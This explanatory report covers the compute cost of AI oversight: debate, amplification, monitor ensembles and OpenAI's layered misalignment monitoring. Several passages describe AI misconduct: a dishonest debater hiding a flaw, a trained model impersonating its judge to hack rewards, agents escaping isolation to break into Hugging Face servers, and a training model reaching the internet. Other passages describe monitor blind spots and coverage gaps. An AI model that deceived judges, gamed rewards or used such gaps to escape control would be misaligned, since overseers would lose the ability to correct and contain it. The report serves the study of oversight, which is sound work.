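A short debate can save the judge time but require an enormous amount of work from the debaters. Irving and colleagues' main theoretical result is that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

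Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to a very large number, such as 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range, and after about 100 rounds only one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. The judge's work is easy, but Bob has to know the correct counts to tell which half is wrong. The best method the paper cites for computing them would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion. The theorem allows this because it puts no limit on the debaters' compute, but a real model that argued honestly might run out of compute before it could expose a lie.

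Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. Suppose that solving a problem takes T steps and S units of memory, and that some steps depend on human judgement. They prove that there is a debate in which

$$\text{honest debater's work} = O(T \log T), \quad \text{verifier's work} = O(S \log T), \quad \text{human judgements} = O(1)$$

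The O means "at most proportional to", and O(1) means a fixed number that doesn't grow with the problem. The verifier is the procedure that runs the debate and collects the human judgements. For a problem of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does around 20 times the work of solving the problem, multiplied by a constant that the formula leaves out. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited compute. Further theorems cover human judgements that vary at random, which the 2018 protocol could not handle.

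This protocol greatly reduces human work, but it makes debates much longer. The debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check, so that an opponent can point to any faulty one. To debate whether a long contract is sound, for example, they have to justify every passage, even though a person checks only a small, fixed number of sentences.

Debates that explore only part of the argument avoid writing all of it out, but they are vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can split an easy claim into many hard subclaims so that at least one is false but nobody can tell which. The honest debater may know there is an error but still need an impossible amount of compute to find it. This happened in earlier experiments with people.

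*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it either, she can't show that Bob's probabilities are wrong, and on average she loses. Bob needs only about as much compute as Alice.

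In return, Alice's correct arguments must be "stable": small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much. For example, if an argument has 100 steps that must all be true, and Bob gives each a 99% chance and treats them as independent, he would give the whole argument only a 37% chance, even if every step is correct. The protocol would reject such an argument unless Alice found a more robust one. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful, but it doesn't help false arguments win. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

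Another way to reduce the work is to remove the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single model proves its answer to an efficient verifier. All these results show that a good strategy exists with a certain amount of compute, but training may not find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing stronger systems should focus on what models can learn.

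### What debate adds to a judge's accuracy

The 2018 experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small classifier, saw only six pixels of each image and identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random. Irving and colleagues then had two players, one honest and one lying, commit to different digits and take turns revealing pixels. The judge picked the right digit 88.9% of the time. To approximate perfect play, the players tried out 10,000 continuations before each move. A single game therefore took about 60,000 evaluations of the judge, which was practical because the judge was so small.

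In 2024, two larger studies tested debates between language models and reached different conclusions. Khan and colleagues used questions about long texts that the debaters could read and the judge could not, and strengthened the debaters by choosing among several drafts. Debate helped both human judges and judges that were weaker models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge saw the same material as the debaters. They found smaller gains over consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Debate probably helped in the first study partly because the debaters could quote evidence that the judge lacked.

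When overseeing a capable model, the harder case is usually a judge that can see everything but can't evaluate it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate in this case on 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic (another copy of the same model) agreed or disagreed with it, and each then made two speeches. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. That makes seven calls: the answer, the critic's response, four speeches and the verdict.

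The measure was macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect answers. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it assigns that label with the share of the answers deserving the label that it finds. The table shows results on the programming problems for Qwen3.5-122B debaters, with either a smaller judge from the same series or a judge as large as the debaters.

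| What the judge sees | Calls | Macro-F1, 35B judge | Macro-F1, 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 2 | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The answer and a one-sided defence of it | 4 | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and one critique | 3 | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| A full debate | 7 | 0.833 | 0.837 |

A single critique helped the small judge as much as a full debate did, with fewer than half the calls. On the puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were the debaters, macro-F1 was 14 and 16 points higher with full debate than with consultancy, and a single critique again did about as well as full debate.

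With two other pairs of models, debate made no measurable difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so its critiques added nothing useful. With a critic, the judges also became less careful. In one pair, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A developer can test for both problems before spending compute on critiques. But the rule that the critic has to be better than the judge is still a hypothesis, because it is based on only five pairs of models.

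*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate led human judges, but not weaker AI judges, to correct their judgements. If that result holds more widely, replacing people with a small model would make debates much cheaper but could also remove this benefit.

### Spending the same compute on the judge

The comparisons above don't show that debate is a good use of compute, because debate used more model calls than the alternatives. Elasky and colleagues therefore ran a preliminary test with two consultants, who each produced and defended their own answer. Adding the second consultant brought no clear improvement for the 35B judge (0.717 against 0.695) and made a smaller judge worse. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that two independent consultants were the strongest baseline in a 2024 study that trained models to debate.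 Elasky and colleagues' test gives the extra compute to the consultants, so it doesn't show how well a judge would do if it could reason for longer or vote over several attempts.

The larger judge in the table is a better comparison. It is the same model as the critic, so using it takes about as much extra compute as adding a critique. The 122B judge reading only the answer has a macro-F1 of 0.801. The 35B judge with a critique reaches 0.846 and needs one additional call to the small model. The critique therefore seems to be the better use of compute, although its advantage is smaller than the small judge's results alone suggest. The full debate with the small judge scores 0.833, only about three points more than the large judge alone, and uses roughly three times as many large-model calls.

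Better instructions can also provide some of debate's benefit without extra compute. When Elasky and colleagues removed several warnings from the small judge's prompt, its score with a one-sided defence rose from 0.692 to 0.774. That cut debate's advantage from 14 points to about 7.

In the three pairs where debate helped, judges who saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts, which makes it less clear what the judge contributes. A developer interested only in accuracy could have skipped the judge and asked the strong model whether the answer was correct. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that the strong model might mislead its overseers. A developer may therefore want a different model to make the decision, and the critique gives that model something specific to check.

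In the earlier example, one 300-token critique and a verdict from an equally large judge would add about 270% to the compute used for the answer, and the full debate would add about 930%. Using them on only 1% of answers would add about 2.7% and 9.3% to total compute, respectively.

### Paying for the calls during training

The main reply to the objection that debate uses too much compute is that a debate doesn't have to run every time a user asks a question. Irving and colleagues write that after training, the model can stop once the debaters have stated their answers. If training has taught the model that dishonest answers lose debates, it should answer honestly without an opponent. The developer then runs debates on only a sample of questions, and each later answer takes one model call.

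A busy service would save a lot of compute by using debate only in training instead of on every live answer. In the seven-call example, a debate with caching takes about ten times as much compute as a direct answer, and learning from the speeches raises that to about 16 times. A million training debates would then take as much compute as adding a debate to 1.75 million live answers. DeepSeek's service, which generated 168 billion tokens in a day, would produce that many 300-token answers in about five minutes. Even if training took a billion debates, the service would save that much compute in about three days.

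There is now some evidence that the training works. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, another wrote a critique, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read both and judged the solution eight times. The first copy's reward was the share of favourable verdicts, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. In the comparison run, the judge saw only the solution. Both runs used eight verdicts, so the critique raised the number of calls per training example only from nine to ten.

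Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy fell even as its rewards rose. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained with access to the correct answers. These figures measure the model's own first solution, so users would get the two-point improvement with no extra compute per answer.

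Training did take more compute in other ways. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles balanced, and half of each batch trained the critic, so the model took longer to reach its best accuracy. They also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because otherwise the critic won almost every debate with long critiques that swayed the judge. Adding a rebuttal helped only when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. With the rebuttal, training under this weak judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge without one. Extra debate can therefore make up for some of a judge's missing reasoning, at least in mathematics.

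Amplification benefits even more from training, because the developer never has to run the full tree. Christiano and colleagues split each question only once, then train the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the improved model answers the subquestions, so a single split produces answers that would previously have needed two levels of splitting. If the model learned perfectly each time, three rounds of six calls would give the same answer as the 156-call tree. The number of calls would grow in proportion to the depth, rather than exponentially as in the full tree.

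In the amplification experiments, producing a training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to each of two models. The model being trained used each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took about as much compute as learning from them, and the method roughly doubled total compute. The model learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, almost as quickly as a model that was given the correct answers. But a program split the problems into parts, so these results don't show whether people can do the same with realistic problems.

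### What one call leaves out

Christiano and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate an amplified system was always less accurate than that system. The model may also reach its answers in a completely different way, since training rewards only the final answer. The developer no longer has a tree of subquestions to inspect when an answer looks wrong.

When debates are run only in training, nobody checks the answers the model gives afterwards. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* distinguishes between designing a process that teaches a model the right behaviour and verifying that the trained model has learned it. Running debates only in training does just the first. The model may still behave badly on questions unlike those in training, and Irving and colleagues say debate was not designed to solve this problem and would need other methods alongside it.

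Using a trained model resembles consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people using deployed systems usually have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, with no opponent to point out mistakes. In experiments where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate. A well-trained model should be wrong much less often, but the user gets no help spotting its mistakes.

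Training a model to debate could slightly increase the compute needed for every later call. If learning to argue takes up some of the model's capacity, the developer may need a larger model to get equally good answers. Irving and colleagues raise this possibility, but they also suggest that practice at finding counterarguments might make the model better at answering.

Researchers have proposed ways to keep some of the checking while using less compute than the full procedure. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the amplified system examines the model whenever training changes it. The compute this takes depends on the number of updates, not the number of users. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose continuing the debate in deployment without a human. The system accepts the first model's output unless the second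 model points out a flaw. This would catch some errors on unfamiliar questions, but the second model has to examine every answer, and the first has to write an argument detailed enough for the second to check.

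## What do ensembles and repeated sampling cost, and what do they add?

Ensembles and resampling repeat the same task so that a developer can compare the results, whereas debate and amplification give each model call a different task. Ensembles repeat the monitor's task, and resampling repeats the task of the model being overseen. In both, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of repeats, but the benefit usually grows much more slowly because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

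### What each repeat costs

If one monitor adds 10% to the compute, three separate monitors of the same size add 30%. Sampling one monitor several times takes much less compute, because it can keep the text in its cache. If writing a token takes three times as much compute as reading one, a monitor that reads 19,323 tokens and writes 233 tokens of reasoning can give a second verdict for about 3.5% more compute than the first verdict alone. Running several probes on the same activations adds almost no compute.

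For resampling, suppose that the model reads R tokens and writes W, that writing costs r times as much as reading, and that the developer draws m outputs on a share f of the steps. If the outputs share one cached prompt, then

$$\text{overhead} = f\,(m-1)\,\frac{rW}{R + rW}$$

For the average Claude.ai exchange, with r = 3, the fraction on the right is 8.6%. Drawing five outputs for every exchange would add 34% to the compute, and drawing five for only 5% of exchanges would add 1.7%. If the model had to process the prompt again for each output, these increases would be 400% and 20%.

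An agent's overhead is closer to the higher figures even with a cache. Most of its transcript is already cached when a step begins, so the step is mostly generating output, and each extra output takes nearly as much compute as the step itself. Comparing the outputs also takes compute. In the Claude.ai example, a monitor a tenth of the model's size that reads the conversation and all five answers would add another 11%. The agent carries out only one of the proposed actions, so tool use isn't repeated. Resampling can help only where the model's behaviour varies, since a model that makes the same harmful choice every time will produce five matching outputs.

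Chip time can grow more slowly than these operation counts, because the chip can load the parameters once and use them for all five outputs. Extra samples may therefore add almost no chip time when a model runs for a single user, but they will add more on a busy service with full batches.

Running repeated calls in parallel adds little delay, because the developer waits only for the slowest one. Three calls to a monitor that takes 33 seconds would take little more than 33 seconds in parallel, but 99 seconds in sequence. Running them in sequence can save compute, though. If the developer flags a case only when two of three monitors classify it as harmful, the developer can skip the third monitor after two harmless verdicts, so it rarely has to run.

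Running the extra monitors only on cases the first one flagged, as in a cascade, takes even less compute, but the extra monitors can then only remove false alarms.

### Three monitors with independent errors

Suppose that each of three monitors misses 20% of bad cases and that the developer flags a case if any of them objects. If their errors are independent, the share that all three miss is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008$$

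Recall rises from 80% to 99.2% for three times the compute. False alarms rise too. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless cases, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless case is

$$1 - 0.99^3 = 0.0297$$

That is about 29,700 flags per million harmless cases, instead of 10,000. A majority rule would reduce false flags to 0.03% of harmless cases, but the monitors would miss 10.4% of bad cases.

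Part of an ensemble's gain in recall comes from flagging more cases. A single monitor with a looser threshold could also flag 3% of harmless cases, and it would catch more bad ones than it did at the stricter threshold, without extra compute. The fair comparison is between the ensemble and this looser monitor, and it makes the ensemble's benefit look smaller.

### The same calculation with shared errors

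Independence is a strong assumption. A bad case that fools one monitor may be disguised or ambiguous in a way that fools the others. A simple model of this supposes that on a share ρ of cases all three monitors give the same verdict, as if they were one monitor, and that on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two monitors' errors is then ρ, and the share of bad cases that all three miss is

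$$0.2\rho + 0.008\,(1 - \rho)$$

| Correlation of errors | Bad cases all three miss | Harmless cases at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.4 | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.56 | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, the ensemble misses more than ten times as many bad cases as it would if the monitors' errors were independent. Adding more monitors would hardly help, because in this model the miss rate cannot fall below 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. Other patterns of shared error would give somewhat different figures for the same correlation.

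Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of independent votes. When n monitors' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Three monitors with a correlation (ρ) of 0.56 provide as much independent information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 uncorrelated monitors. This effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many monitors a developer adds, so the limit is 2.5 for a correlation of 0.4. The effective number alone doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

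### How similar the mistakes are

Two large studies in 2025 found that language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different developers.

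In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models' answers overlap than chance would predict given their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

In a second experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A monitor that resembles the model it oversees may therefore be a poor check on it, whether used alone or in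 an ensemble.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On 400 general pairs, the models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent errors would predict. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset the correlation was 0.60. There a majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the three models averaged 71% individually. (Some of that loss may come from counting ties as errors.)

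In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and the first five supplied 90% of that. The panel was right 72% of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

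Some of these "errors" are really disagreements with the human majority on ambiguous items. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.7 effective votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) estimates that 32 models provided only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes on similar data.

A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that averaging three judges was generally about as accurate as using one well-chosen judge, but on one mathematics task averaging cut the squared error from 1.61 to 0.58. In Kohli's tests the best single model matched or beat the panel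 on every dataset, but a developer needs labelled data to identify that model, and an ensemble partly serves to reduce the risk of choosing the wrong one.

None of these studies tested monitors that check for harmful actions by an agent. Correlations could be higher or lower for such monitors, and they could differ between missed cases and false alarms.

### Panels of small models

Three monitors can cost less than one large one if each is small enough. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for this with a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, which cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo at the prices of the time. On one set of questions with reference answers, the panel's chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.76, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4.

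Most of that advantage came from the choice of models and not from voting. Haiku alone scored 0.75 on the same questions, and on another set it slightly beat the panel. GPT-4 improved to 0.73 when the researchers told it not to overthink. Verga and colleagues argue that running small models in parallel is generally faster than running one large model, but they didn't measure the speed.

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) repeated the comparison with current models. A panel of three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, graded 200 proofs for $1.73 and agreed with human pass-or-fail decisions 85.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 matched that rate for $32.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84% for $7.07. But GPT-OSS-120B alone reached 87.5% for $0.32. Over four runs, GPT-OSS-120B's average fell to 85.1%, and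 DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best single judge at 88.1%, slightly ahead of the panel's 87.4%.

Grayzel also ran the three small models on 1,000 proofs, so the independence calculation can be checked against real data. The rates below are calculated from the paper's precision and recall, counting an incorrect proof as a bad case and a failing grade as a flag.

| Who decides | Bad proofs missed | Good proofs flagged | Cost per 200 proofs |
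|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.6% | 18.8% | $0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.2% | 11.1% | $0.32 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 27.8% | 4.7% | $0.71 |
| Any one of the three | 6.8% | 22.3% | $1.73 |
| At least two of the three | 16.2% | 8.8% | $1.73 |

If the three models' errors had been independent, all three would have missed 0.5% of the bad proofs (0.096 × 0.182 × 0.278). All three actually missed 6.8%, about 14 times as many. The strictest rule missed about 30% fewer bad proofs than DeepSeek alone, but it cost 2.5 times as much and flagged more good proofs. The majority rule missed fewer bad proofs and flagged fewer good ones than GPT-OSS-120B, but it cost five times as much.

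The panel was also more consistent between runs. Under the strictest rule, its agreement with human graders had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, compared with more than two for the less stable single models. For a monitor that has to apply the same standard every day, this consistency may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

All the judges could compare the proof with a correct solution, which a monitor usually doesn't have. Grayzel cites a concurrent study in which judges had no reference solutions and the low-cost ones were about 10% less accurate than frontier models. The same caution applies to *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which gave 16 models with at most 14 billion parameters the correct answers and asked them to grade solutions. The best model was right 89.55% of the time, and combining three of the top five added only 0.06 percentage points.

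### Monitors that differ

The easiest ways to get another vote add little independent information. Kohli found that new prompts and a higher temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, left the panel's effective number of votes almost unchanged. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it from 2.2 to 1.9. At a temperature of zero, repeated votes can be identical. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), three low-cost models each gave the same scores in five repeated runs on each of 14 test items. That consistency was a reason to use them as a panel, at 81% less than the price of the flagship models, but it also means that asking any of them again would have wasted compute.

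Models from different developers can still make correlated errors. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from two developers. Mixing strong and weak models worked better. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the error correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models was only 0.07 on the general pairs. Adding five small models to six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of independent models, from 1.9 to 3.8, for little extra compute. On the safety pairs, majority accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3%. But on the general pairs, the mixed panel of eleven was less accurate than a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok, at 91.5% against 93.3%, because the weaker models' votes counted as much as the stronger models' votes.

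Replacing a panel's members can be better than adding more. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. A monitor that works differently can also add diversity. In Anthropic's production cascade, the probe's mistakes overlap relatively little with those of the text classifier that follows it.

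A developer can measure how correlated the models' errors are before deploying an ensemble. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 labelled items, which takes a trivial amount of compute. For safety monitors, though, the items have to include enough harmful cases to show which ones the monitors miss together. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, finding 200 harmful examples would require searching about two million conversations, and three monitors with 80% recall would each miss only about 40 of those examples.

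## How much compute do AI developers now spend on oversight?

OpenAI has disclosed more than any other developer about how much compute its oversight uses. Between October 2025 and October 2026, it published two compute figures and described several generations of its monitoring. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described some of what they monitor internally, but Anthropic has published overhead figures only for the classifiers it runs on users' conversations.

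### Safety Reasoner, October 2025

The 16% figure comes from Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's tool for judging content against a written policy. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its labels matched human experts' judgements. The tool checks images and videos step by step while OpenAI's models generate them, and is also one of the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

For topics such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers select what Safety Reasoner processes. They detect the topic rather than harm, so the share they pass on depends mostly on how often users raise that topic. If 2% of conversations concerned biology, Safety Reasoner would have to process at least those, although nearly all would be harmless. In a product for biologists, it would have to process almost everything. This, along with OpenAI's habit of starting with strict policies, may partly explain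 why the share of compute varied between launches.

OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight version of the tool, takes so much time and compute that it is hard to run on all of a platform's content. It also says that ordinary classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. For familiar risks with plenty of examples, then, an ordinary classifier may well do better with less compute.

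The reasoning model doesn't have to be very large, either. In OpenAI's internal test of applying several policies at once, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard (about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters) were more accurate than GPT-5 Thinking.

### Internal coding agents, March 2026

By March 2026, OpenAI was also monitoring its own coding agents for misaligned behaviour, or actions that conflict with what the company or the user intended. According to *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026), the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort. It read the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought and tool calls, and passed only suspicious interactions to people. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor missed less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly in custom or local setups.

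A monitor like this can use as much compute as the agent. Suppose the two are the same size, and the agent processes 100,000 tokens, of which it writes 5,000. If writing a token takes three times as much compute as reading one, the agent uses 95,000 + 15,000 = 110,000 units. A monitor that reads the transcript once and writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning uses 115,000, an overhead of about 105%. This was probably practical for OpenAI because its own staff's coding was a small part of its total inference.

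Actual coverage later fell short of 99.9%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, reports one of their findings, that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. If a monitor flags 90% of the bad cases it receives but a tenth of the traffic never reaches it, it flags 81% of all bad cases. The test was a pilot, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published summary. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems.

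The 99.9% figure also covered only one kind of work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not turned on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations.

### Roughly 20% of monitored inference, August 2026

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident. Previously, it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its frontier models, and had not covered every training run or other use that involved tools. The new system first ran activation probes on every token the model sampled. The probes passed possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last.

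OpenAI's 20% estimate is for this staged system. If having an equally large model read and reason about everything would take roughly the 105% calculated above, the staged system used about a fifth as much compute for the same amount of activity. Using less compute made it much easier to monitor training and evaluations as well as coding.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstated the overhead by describing it as a fifth of a computing cluster. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100 units of inference, it uses 20 of the 120 units, or a sixth. Its share of the whole cluster would be smaller still if the cluster also did other work.

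In reinforcement learning, the share is smaller still, because the model also has to learn from what it writes. For a model with N parameters, sampling a token and training on it take about 8N operations in all. Monitoring at 20% of the 2N for sampling adds 0.4N, or 5%. In chip time it would be closer to 10%, if sampling takes three times as long per operation as training does. (This assumes that the model writes most of the tokens itself and trains on each one once.)

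An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Register* that the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek. OpenAI would then have to accept lower margins or recover the money through its general prices. The 20% came from research, which users don't pay for by the token.

### The four layers, October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes an expanded version of the system. The system now covers every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The table combines the accounts in Diario TI and in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

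| Layer | What it does | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Score the model's internal activity | Monitored activity, except frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic |
| 1. Model reviewer | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Activity the probes flag, a random 5% of the rest, and everything that skips the probes |
| 2. Investigating agent | Reads the agent's full history and can run code to test evidence | Cases the reviewer flags |
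| 3. Automated investigation | Compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents | Cases from sensitive work, such as training, evaluations and internal Codex use |

OpenAI added the random 5% because it is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. If the probes missed 200 bad cases in a month, the reviewer would read about ten of them, which could be enough to reveal a weakness in the probes. The sample is less useful for stopping any one incident, since a single missed case has only a 5% chance of being in it. If an incident involved 20 cases, each sampled independently, there would be a 64% chance that the reviewer would read at least one.

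The sample also limits how much compute the probes can save. If the probes flag a share p of activity, the share that the reviewer has to read is

$$p + 0.05\,(1 - p)$$

The reviewer would read 5% of activity even if the probes flagged nothing, so the probes can cut the reviewer's compute by at most a factor of 20. If the probes flagged 5.5%, the share that Anthropic's probe passed on in production, the reviewer would read 10.2%.

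Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, which reads all of it. In the 5.5% example, skipping the probes makes the reviewer's compute about ten times as high. NDTV Profit gives "the sensitivity of the probes" as the reason for skipping them, which could mean that they raise too many false alarms on this work or that they miss too much. If the problem is false alarms, skipping the probes increases compute far less. Probes that flagged 80% of the traffic would still leave the reviewer with 81% of it to read, so reading everything would take only 23% more compute.

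In August, OpenAI had described probes at every sampled token as the start of its monitoring, without mentioning these exceptions. Either the design changed or the earlier description was simplified. In both cases, the 20% is an average over work with very different costs. For example, if monitoring added 4% to the compute for work that the probes screen and 40% for work that skips them, the average would be 20% when 44% of the monitored compute skipped the probes. (OpenAI has not published the real numbers.)

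The reviewer's compute use also depends on how often it runs and which model it uses. For frontier training and internal Codex use, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarizes earlier work to free up context. OpenAI is moving towards running it at least every 30 minutes. These extra checks should add little compute if the reviewer caches earlier text.

OpenAI found that reviewers built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna. But OpenAI had written the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind, which explains part of the difference. It did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders can't judge whether switching to another model would be a reasonable way to save compute.

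Detailed investigation costs far more per case than a first review. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model calls to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. Dividing the whole sum among them gives about $300 per transcript, but the true cost was lower because the money also covered analysis of 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. Even so, such an investigation is practical only for the few cases that earlier checks have selected.

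### Alerts and the people who answer them

High-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but people can't respond to every alert at every hour. OpenAI pages staff at night only for alerts from frontier training. For most other work it pages them only during working hours, and it has turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. According to Diario TI, false alarms are the obstacle to responding around the clock. More compute would help only if it made the alerts more accurate.

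To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems, which would have left plenty of time to stop the agents. But nobody has published an independent check of this result, and OpenAI had already studied the incident when it improved its monitors, so a new incident might be harder to detect.

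Besides the replay, there is one live case. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning while it strengthened the isolation.

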